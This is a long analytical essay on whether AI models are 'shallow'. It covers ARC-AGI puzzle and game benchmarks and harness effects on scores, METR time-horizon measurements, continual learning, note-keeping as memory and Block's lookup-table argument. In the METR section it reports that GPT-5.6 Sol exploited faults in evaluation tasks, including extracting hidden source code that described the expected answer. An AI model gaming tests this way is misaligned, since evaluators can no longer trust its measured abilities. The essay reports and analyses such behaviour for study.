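| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
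|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays twenty hands | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Plays 20,000 hands | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Plays twenty hands, with built-in knowledge | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

All three would score the same on an ordinary test. Under the formula, the system that played twenty hands scores nearly five times as high as the one that played 20,000. The extra practice lowers the score both by adding to the system's experience and by making the test less unfamiliar.

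Nobody can work out the formula's exact values, even for a card game, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. The formula therefore isn't a usable criterion by itself, but test designers can use it to decide what to control. Chollet recommends comparing systems only over a similar range of tasks and with similar prior knowledge. A test that compares machines with people should therefore require only what people know from birth or soon after, which psychologists call core knowledge. This includes some basic geometry and the knowledge that objects persist and collide and that some things act on purpose.

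### Two sets of puzzles

Chollet built a test along these lines, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so learning one shouldn't help much with the next. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person needs about 30 seconds for a puzzle.

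The puzzles remained hard for AI for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved around 20% of them with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, and most entrants copied this approach for the next three years. Larger language models barely helped. In the 2024 competition, entrants reached 53.5% by training a model further during the test. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, made another large advance. The best models of November 2026 score 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores.

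The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have rules with several steps, and people spend about five minutes on each one. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. Many entrants used what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a refinement loop, in which a program repeatedly revises its proposed solution using feedback. Commercial models improved from below 20% with GPT-5 to 90.4% with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

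This could mean that models had become much better at picking up unfamiliar rules, or that developers had trained them specifically for these puzzles too. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence for the second explanation. The foundation stores each colour as a number, and its instructions to the model did not name the test or the colours. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC puzzles. Its training data almost certainly included ARC data.

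The foundation also describes how a developer could exploit this. A model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them, and checks the solutions automatically. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, little in the real test is new to the model, even if every question is secret. The foundation believes something like this happened to both tests, though perhaps not deliberately.

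That seems likely, but the colour numbers show only that the data was there, not how much it helped. Reasoning clearly mattered as well, because in March 2026 the newest models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without it, although they had presumably seen much of the same data. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that networks with only seven million weights, and no general training beforehand, had become competitive on these puzzles. This raises more doubt about the tests themselves, since nobody would call a network that has only learned to do ARC puzzles a general intelligence.

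### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with games. An ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until they do. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, what is dangerous, and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

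The designers tried hard to make prior knowledge useless. They banned letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers, and avoided similarities to existing video games. To check that two of their games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. This resembles Chollet's use of short programs. They keep 110 of the 135 games private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

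The score depends on how many actions a system uses. For each level, the foundation takes the number used by the median person who finished it, divides it by the number the system used, and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions and the system took 20, the system gets 25% for that level. If the system took 100, it gets 1%. Squaring lowers the scores of systems that try everything until something works. Beating the human figure earns a small bonus on that level, but the total can't exceed 100%. Later levels count more, so a system that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

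In terms of Chollet's formula, this measures experience within the game and leaves out the rest of the denominator. It also doesn't count thinking, so a model can write a hundred pages of reasoning before it presses a key and still use only one action.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. When it says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one. Many games had six or more finishers, but an ordinary person would still fail some of them. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. This is very unlikely because someone who finished every level with 50% more actions than the median would score only 44%. The games use ordinary people as their standard, which many definitions of AGI fail to do, but many ordinary people would score well below 100%.

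### The rise to GPT-6 Astra

When the games came out, every leading model scored below 1%. The scores then rose remarkably fast:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the test's release in March 2026) | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

These scores all come from the foundation's standard set-up, but Astra scored 99.9% in a different one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score and says that the model "saturates" the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two models had not taken the same test.

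The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each frame of the game to the model and sends back its move. With the standard harness, the model starts each turn with only the notes it chose to write down on earlier turns. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also saves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

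| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting matters a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Oddly, low effort does worse than none with the standard harness.

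OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before. In July it reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. No leading model on the official list had got past the first level. Its overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that harnesses built for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. That distinction seems right. The adapter also matches the conditions for the people in the study more closely, since they didn't lose their train of thought after every key press. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and ARC Prize now reports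 scores from both.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a system that could finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. Instead, once the leading models figure out how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

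The median for each level leaves out people who gave up on it, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. But people were also at a disadvantage. The foundation paid them $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to press keys quickly and see what happened, while Astra had no time limit between moves. It is hard to say how many fewer actions people would have taken if they had been paid to use fewer.

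If the bill for Astra's best run covers the 55 games in the set it played, each game cost about $340. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra is therefore much more expensive than a person at present, although the price of a given ability has tended to fall quickly.

### Why the scores rose

Models may have become better at reasoning about unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize gives this explanation for Opus 5, and Astra's notes support it, because they show work that doesn't look like reciting stored answers. For each game, Astra invented a compact notation to record where things were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. When it could also write code, it built small programs for particular games. In a maze with guards, for example, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, and it checked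 its predictions against what it saw.

Some of the rise may have come from better perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on these games depend on perception rather than planning. The designers had argued the opposite. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around Opus 4.6 using three public games. In a variant of another public game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, so it could evidently perceive the grid well enough when it had the right strategy. But this result covers only one kind of game, and the harness let the model examine the grids with code, which may have helped it perceive them. If poor perception held the early models back, their scores below 1% were weak evidence that they were slow learners, and the later rise exaggerates how much models' learning improved.

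Developers may also have trained models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public. It also describes Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type. The results do fit that explanation, but they don't show what Anthropic trained on, and Opus 4.8 could have done better on a single game by chance.

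### Results since September

Other companies caught up within weeks. Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5% in October 2026. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if the same harness produced them, but the leading models have little room left to improve on this benchmark.

Lower-ranked models are more informative about what the tests measure. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8% on the same tests. If all three measured how efficiently a system picks up something new, we would expect each model's scores to be closer together. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are longer and scored more harshly, which explains some of the gap. But the scores also fit the foundation's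 suspicion that developers had learned to train for the puzzles in the first two tests. By the same reasoning, the leading models' results on the games may look less impressive once there is a fourth test.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra matched people on ARC Prize's test, but the foundation had said at the outset that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This is mostly because the games, unlike most real work, have a small, fixed format, rules that never change at random, and a definite goal that the player either reaches or doesn't. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had earlier described the games as the lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. A system that can't handle them will struggle elsewhere too, but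 it may also fail at harder tasks after mastering them.

It would be unfair to accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts, because it gave the warning before any model had passed the test, and it credits Astra with a "step-function change" in ability. But under a definition that mentions "any skill", one can always say that a system that passes a particular test still isn't general. The foundation says it is considering tests of open-ended invention and of systems that improve themselves. Most people would do badly at inventing things and have never tried to build a better mind, so ordinary people might not count as general under either test.

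### Whether to count pre-training and evolution

Astra's developers trained it on an enormous amount of text before it played the games, and its score doesn't account for this. Joscha Bach, who objects to how much text models need, could say that Astra learned the games quickly because of that earlier training.

The human players didn't start from nothing either. They were adults with decades of experience, some of it presumably with video games, and evolution had shaped their ancestors' brains for hundreds of millions of years. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count any of that against them, so counting the model's whole past would bias the comparison against the model.

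Chollet's formula treats this more evenly than either side does, because it counts everything relevant that a system has when it starts, whatever the source. Pre-training counts as prior knowledge if the test begins with the finished model, and as experience if it begins with the untrained network. The formula puts both in the denominator.

Whether pre-training counts as experience or as prior knowledge does matter for slow learners, however. Suppose a network has to be trained on the same fact a hundred times before it retains it. If pre-training is experience, the formula can count the fact a hundred times, because it is still new to the network each time. If pre-training is prior knowledge, the fact counts only once, because the finished model contains it once. Someone who shares Bach's complaint should therefore insist on counting pre-training as experience.

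Either way, only the part of a model's training that is relevant to the task counts, so the usual comparison between the number of words a model has read and the number a child has heard is misleading. If the games are novel, as their designers intended, all those books contribute very little to a solution, and the dispute hardly affects the result. If developers trained their models on thousands of similar games, that training could contribute a lot, and the formula would lower the model's rating accordingly. The ARC-AGI-3 score is not adjusted for such training.

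Chollet describes evolution as a low-bandwidth source of prior knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, much of it unrelated to thinking, while GPT-3's weights take up several hundred gigabytes. People can't have inherited anything close to a library's worth of knowledge, and certainly not the rules of chess.

But here too, the formula depends on how relevant prior knowledge is, not how much of it there is. Evolution may have given people an expectation that objects stay put, push one another and sometimes chase us. This could take very little space and still be a large part of what a player needs for ARC-AGI-3, because the designers built the games on that kind of knowledge. A model has to get it from training. So the low bandwidth of evolution means that people can't have inherited many detailed facts, but their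 advantage at the start of these games could still be large.

Bach is interested in how efficiently the whole training process produces a capable model, and by that measure people may well still be far ahead. How quickly the finished model learns something new is a separate question. Users see only the finished model, and they can't tell from a conversation how much text it was trained on. If inefficient training is part of why they find it shallow, the inefficiency must affect how the model behaves, presumably by making it much worse at whatever the training didn't cover.

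### If a quick learner still seems shallow

Fable 5.2, which produced a joyless course and a 182-page paper for Mollick, scored 97.7% on the games. Someone who agrees with his complaints could conclude that the games measure efficiency too narrowly, or that his complaints weren't about efficiency.

There is a good case that the games are too narrow. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models do well in a field if they have enough knowledge of it and if developers can check their answers exactly, since training can then reward the reasoning that worked. It adds that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field in this way. That is somewhat exaggerated, since plenty of good lawyers reason badly about medicine. If the argument about models is right, the games were a poor place to look for the remaining gap, because a program can tell at once whether a player has won. Mollick found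 the model weak in areas that nobody can check automatically, such as whether a literature course is dull or a paper has grown too long.

This version of the complaint could be tested. A researcher could give a model and a person new to the work the same introduction to a task with an unusual local standard of quality, such as writing labels for a small museum whose curator has firm and peculiar tastes. The researcher would then count how many corrections each needs before the curator is satisfied with new labels, much as actions are counted in the games. If models needed many more corrections than people, they would still be inefficient learners where success has no exact check, and "shallow" would be a fair summary. Mollick's experience is mixed evidence, since his model needed few corrections for any one fault but relied on him to find the faults.

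The other conclusion is that people who call language models shallow never meant that they learn inefficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. Ordinary uses of "shallow" support this doubt. An elderly historian may take months to learn to use a new telephone, and may never master a card game, without anyone thinking her shallow. We would more readily use the word for someone who learns any game in minutes but has nothing interesting to say about any subject.

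The failures that first gave models this reputation also had little to do with learning. Some models answer an altered version of the doctor riddle as if it were the original, though they could avoid the mistake by reading the question, without learning a new skill. A child who learns slowly could presumably still have the deeper "mental gears" that Yudkowsky and Soares find missing in ChatGPT.

Both conclusions may be right about different people. Marcus complains that models fail in novel circumstances, so he should care about the results on the games, though he can reasonably ask for a broader test. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the working model Astra built of each game is probably more relevant than the number of keys it pressed, because building one is at least some evidence of gears.

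## Keeping what is learned and working for a long time

A model that masters a puzzle game, which takes minutes to learn, may still lose track of a project that lasts for weeks. When some people call a model shallow, they mean that it works well for an hour but can't keep that up for a month. This would explain why users admire a model in a short session but are disappointed when they give it a whole job.

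### Generality against the clock

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo turned this idea into a definition. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them. A one-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI would beat them at founding a company or becoming proficient in a new field. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

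The time limit applies only to the people. The system can take any amount of time, so t measures how demanding the tasks are.

The proposal captures a difference that a test with a single deadline would miss. Suppose a model's report is better than anything an expert could write in an hour, but giving the model more time doesn't improve it. The expert's report keeps improving for weeks, and after a month it is better than the model's. This fairly describes the impression that language models are shallow compared to humans.

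Ngo expected long tasks to be harder for models, partly because the longer a model works, the less its situation resembles anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, so developers can collect fewer examples. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He guessed, very roughly, that t would grow tenfold every 18 months.

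An ordinary person would not meet Mollick's definition of AGI, or the definition of t-AGI for any length of time. Ngo chose experts as the standard because most people have hardly any experience with most tasks.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Nobody has tested models on most cognitive tasks at every length. The closest measure to this is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR observed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, often have the skills for each step but struggle to complete the steps in sequence.

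METR starts by paying professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. METR then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. In terms of odds, the curve is

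p / (1 − p) = (H / t)ᵇ,

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the odds are even when t equals H.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model's time horizon is not the length of time it can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed, so a model may take twenty minutes to complete a task that takes a person two hours. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Succeeding at such tasks does require keeping track of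 what has happened.

Still, the horizon depends on the ordinary difficulty of tasks as well as on endurance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed only because of occasional slips, we would expect mixed results on nearly all of these tasks. The tasks it never completed probably required something it couldn't do at all.

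### From half the time to almost always

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the rest of the curve. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (16 / 3.1)ᵇ = 4, which gives b ≈ 0.84. Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 44%.

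| Success rate | Odds | Length of task on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4 minutes |

By this calculation, someone who needs the model to succeed 99 times in 100 can trust it only with tasks that take a person about four minutes. That would partly explain why a model with a 16-hour horizon can still seem unreliable.

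But the 99% figure goes well beyond the data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. For example, if one task in a hundred is impossible, even a perfect system can't score above 99%.

The four-minute estimate of the 99% horizon could also easily be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. The model's 50% horizon of 16 hours is at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR calls any measurement above that unreliable. If the real 50% horizon was 30 hours and the 80% horizon was unchanged, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would fall to about one minute, even though the model would be better at long tasks than we had thought. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon as four hours. With a 50% horizon of 16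 hours, that would raise the 99% horizon to about ten minutes.

It is also unclear how people would compare. METR averages only the successful attempts, so its task lengths don't show how often the professionals failed. A freelance programmer who takes on an unfamiliar 16-hour job won't succeed 99% of the time either.

### Newer estimates

Estimates near the upper limit of the test were very uncertain even before Mythos Preview. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR more often had to guess how long those would take people. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. But in January she had predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours,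 and by March she thought her predictions for software engineering were much too conservative.

Cheating made the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

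METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

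METR's estimate for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about four minutes. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown 600-fold in three and a half years, or tenfold about every 15 months. Ngo's rough guess of 18 months was quite good, at least for software, but it was about most cognitive tasks, and about beating experts rather than succeeding half the time.

### Why a week on the test is not a week at work

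Naam compares these horizons with figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own staff's use of AI. The AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give estimates of roughly six and nine hours, respectively, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

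Part of the gap comes from whom the models are compared with. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, like a freelancer or an employee in their first week. Naam reports an estimate that an employee who already knows the project may do the same work up to ten times faster. If knowing the project accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of three or four is left. Naam also compares real work with an extrapolation from a general index of ability, so some of the remaining gap may be an error in the extrapolation.

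The rest probably has to do with the kind of work. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks were unrealistic. A program could score every answer, no task involved other agents, and few penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) adds that goals at work often change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done a task well.

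The tenfold difference between a newcomer and an experienced colleague is a large part of what people gain from a month in a job. METR has a good reason to remove it, since a test should give the model and the person the same information. But a model with a horizon of a week has therefore matched only competent people who are new to the work. When people complain that such a model isn't good for a month, they may mean that it doesn't learn the job as a person who stays would.

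### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made this argument in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his work, such as editing transcripts. Their first attempts were decent, but the models didn't improve over the following weeks as a human assistant would. He thinks employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements.

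Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing detailed instructions for the next student, who has never played either. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Patel grants that a model can pick up a user's preferences within a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. The obvious approach is to keep adjusting the model's weights after it goes into service, but a network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it learned earlier. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then adjust its weights using those notes. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without access to the text, rose from about 33% to 47%.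 But as it trained on more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

Commercial developers mostly work around the problem by letting a model read a very long text, such as all the code for a project, or giving it a search tool that finds relevant documents. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 zero for storing new memories, call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. Rereading a long record takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and the researchers expect it to fail for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. They say search hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its interactions with a user.

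### Whether notes count as memory

People use workarounds too. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what ordinary memory does for other people, so it should count as part of his memory as long as he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he has written. By this standard, testing a model's memory with its outside tools switched off is like testing Otto's without his notebook.

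Some evidence now supports Greg Brockman's remark that note-keeping goes "unreasonably far". GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning between turns, even with the same weights. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do when they have to answer without writing out any reasoning. On 43 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes, and this kind of horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. METR's horizons are in hours or days and double about three times as fast. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different, but much of the models' growing ability to work for a long time seems to depend on what they write down for themselves.

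A commenter on Ngo's proposal makes the best case against treating notes as equivalent to knowledge in a network's weights. He helped to design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. After puzzling over it for a month or two, he had developed many concepts of his own for the device. If someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad consequences and think of ways round the bad ones, even if nobody had raised the question before. He thinks that a network can do things with knowledge in its weights that it can't do with knowledge in its input, and that no text, however long, would make GPT-2 perform like its much larger successor, GPT-3.

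GPT-2 was too weak to make good use of any notes, so the example is less convincing when applied to a model that can read a long technical document and reason about it for an hour. Such a model may never have the engineer's instant grasp of the lidar, but it could perhaps reach the same answers more slowly, and Ngo's definition puts no limit on how long it takes. Whether it would reach them is an empirical question. Notes can record that a certain laser caused trouble, but they have to be unusually good to convey everything an experienced engineer would notice about the next laser. People often have the same problem when they take over a colleague's project with only the colleague's notes.

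This suggests a way to test whether notes count as learning. A model works on something for a month, then a fresh copy gets its notes, and both answer new questions. If neither does better than a fresh copy without the notes, the model learned nothing lasting. If both do as well as a person who spent a month on the same work, it hardly matters where the knowledge is stored.

### The Pokémon games

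The Pokémon player that went round in loops was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic streamed playing *Pokémon Red* in early 2025. In this 1990s game, the player explores a world, collects creatures and beats eight gym leaders in battle. The model kept notes on what it had learned in a file that the harness gave it. The harness also regularly replaced the recent history with a summary, because the whole game was far too long for the model to read back. The model could state sensible goals and win battles, but it spent about three days in a single cave that children get through in an hour or so.

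In May 2025, a later model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game, and GPT-5 completed *Pokémon Red* that August. Independent programmers ran both attempts and gave the models more help than Claude had. Gemini's harness, for example, kept a map of the places the model had visited and provided programs for finding routes. The runs show that the loops weren't a permanent limit on this kind of system, but because of the extra help, they don't show how much the models themselves had improved.

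Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes in more detail what goes wrong over a long game. Once the record in front of the model grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. It could still read the record, so forgetting doesn't explain the repetition. Errors that got into its goals and summaries could also take a very long time to correct. For example, Gemini became convinced that it needed tea to get past a guard, and spent many hours looking for it. The player does need tea in a later remake, but it doesn't exist in the original game, which Gemini was playing.

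Otto's notebook works as memory partly because he can trust it. If he wrote down a wrong address, he would presumably find no museum there and correct the page. Gemini, however, kept looking for the tea. Players of old games have also wasted whole afternoons on false rumours, but most people would eventually doubt them. This ability to doubt one's own notes has little to do with how much one can store.

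### If a model can work for a month

A system could work for a long time and still be shallow. A clerk who copies a register for a year needs patience and a good filing system, but the last page takes no more thought than the first. METR excludes work like this from its long tasks, which helps, but some tasks that can't be split up are still routine. The lidar engineer makes a similar distinction. He expects models to follow the plot of a very long novel soon, but he thinks language models will never spend a month on original research without new methods.

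Ngo replied that the difference is smaller than it looks, because an expert who spends a month summarising a long book will also explore a rich set of connected ideas. Ngo expected models to take much longer to match that summary than to produce a passable one. He may be right about the best summaries, but then the task is hard because of the quality required. A model that finishes a passable summary in ten minutes and learns nothing more in the rest of the month is still shallow at the task.

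METR's November update tested quality more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To interpret the design result, we'd need to know how many human designs the staff would have found useful, since researchers discard most of their own ideas too. Still, models that can complete a week of programming did badly at something an experienced researcher might sketch in an afternoon. Working longer wouldn't obviously help, just as more time only made Mollick's research paper longer.

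The engineer's account of his lidar work suggests a better test than the length of the task. A model and a person would each work with the same unfamiliar machine, or a computer simulation of one, for a month. At the end of each week, both would have a few minutes to answer new questions about how the machine would behave after some change. The model could keep any notes. The person's answers should improve from week to week as they come to understand the machine. If the model's answers improved as much, it would be hard to go on calling it shallow in this sense, even if it consulted a file before every reply. If its answers were no better in the fourth week than in the first, a month of work would not have improved its understanding of the machine.

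## How an answer is produced, and whether it is new

Someone who calls a model shallow may accept all its answers and object only to how it arrived at them. In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Krishnan (2025) recalls being so sure at school that his memory was terrible that he rederived every formula he needed in each exam. A classmate who had memorised the formulas could have handed in identical answers. We would still say the two knew the subject differently, and we would expect Krishnan to do better if the examiner asked for a formula that wasn't in the textbook.

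In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suggest that current models such as ChatGPT may lack some important component of general intelligence that a child has, and make up for it with massive practice and memorisation. A definition of AGI based only on results could miss this difference.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known argument that results aren't enough for intelligence is in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block attacks the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He asks us to imagine programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour, which would be an enormous but finite list. They keep only the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps judging the replies by asking what Block's Aunt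 Bertha would say.

They then store this list in a very simple machine that only searches the list and types sentences from it. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, again picks one at random, and types its fourth sentence.

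The machine would reply sensibly for an hour whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His brilliant games are no evidence that he can play chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

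One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good reply to someone who offers an analysis of the concept, but it is weaker against an explication in Carnap's sense, since a definition can be very useful even if it misclassifies machines that will never exist.

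Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, held that the task of intelligence is to keep a search from growing exponentially. One could amend the definition to require sensible replies without such growth. Block answers that this amendment supports his own argument, because it is a condition on the machine's internal process. He also finds it ambiguous. If a system only has to delay exponential growth for long enough, a smaller look-up machine with a few conversational tricks might qualify. Human brains might fail a stricter requirement to avoid exponential growth altogether.

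Another objection is that the machine would give itself away, for example by knowing nothing about recent events. Block says that it could imitate a castaway who has missed the last 25 years. A stronger reply is that the list covers everything the judge might type, so it includes a sensible response to any news the judge might mention, and the machine would even seem to learn during the hour.

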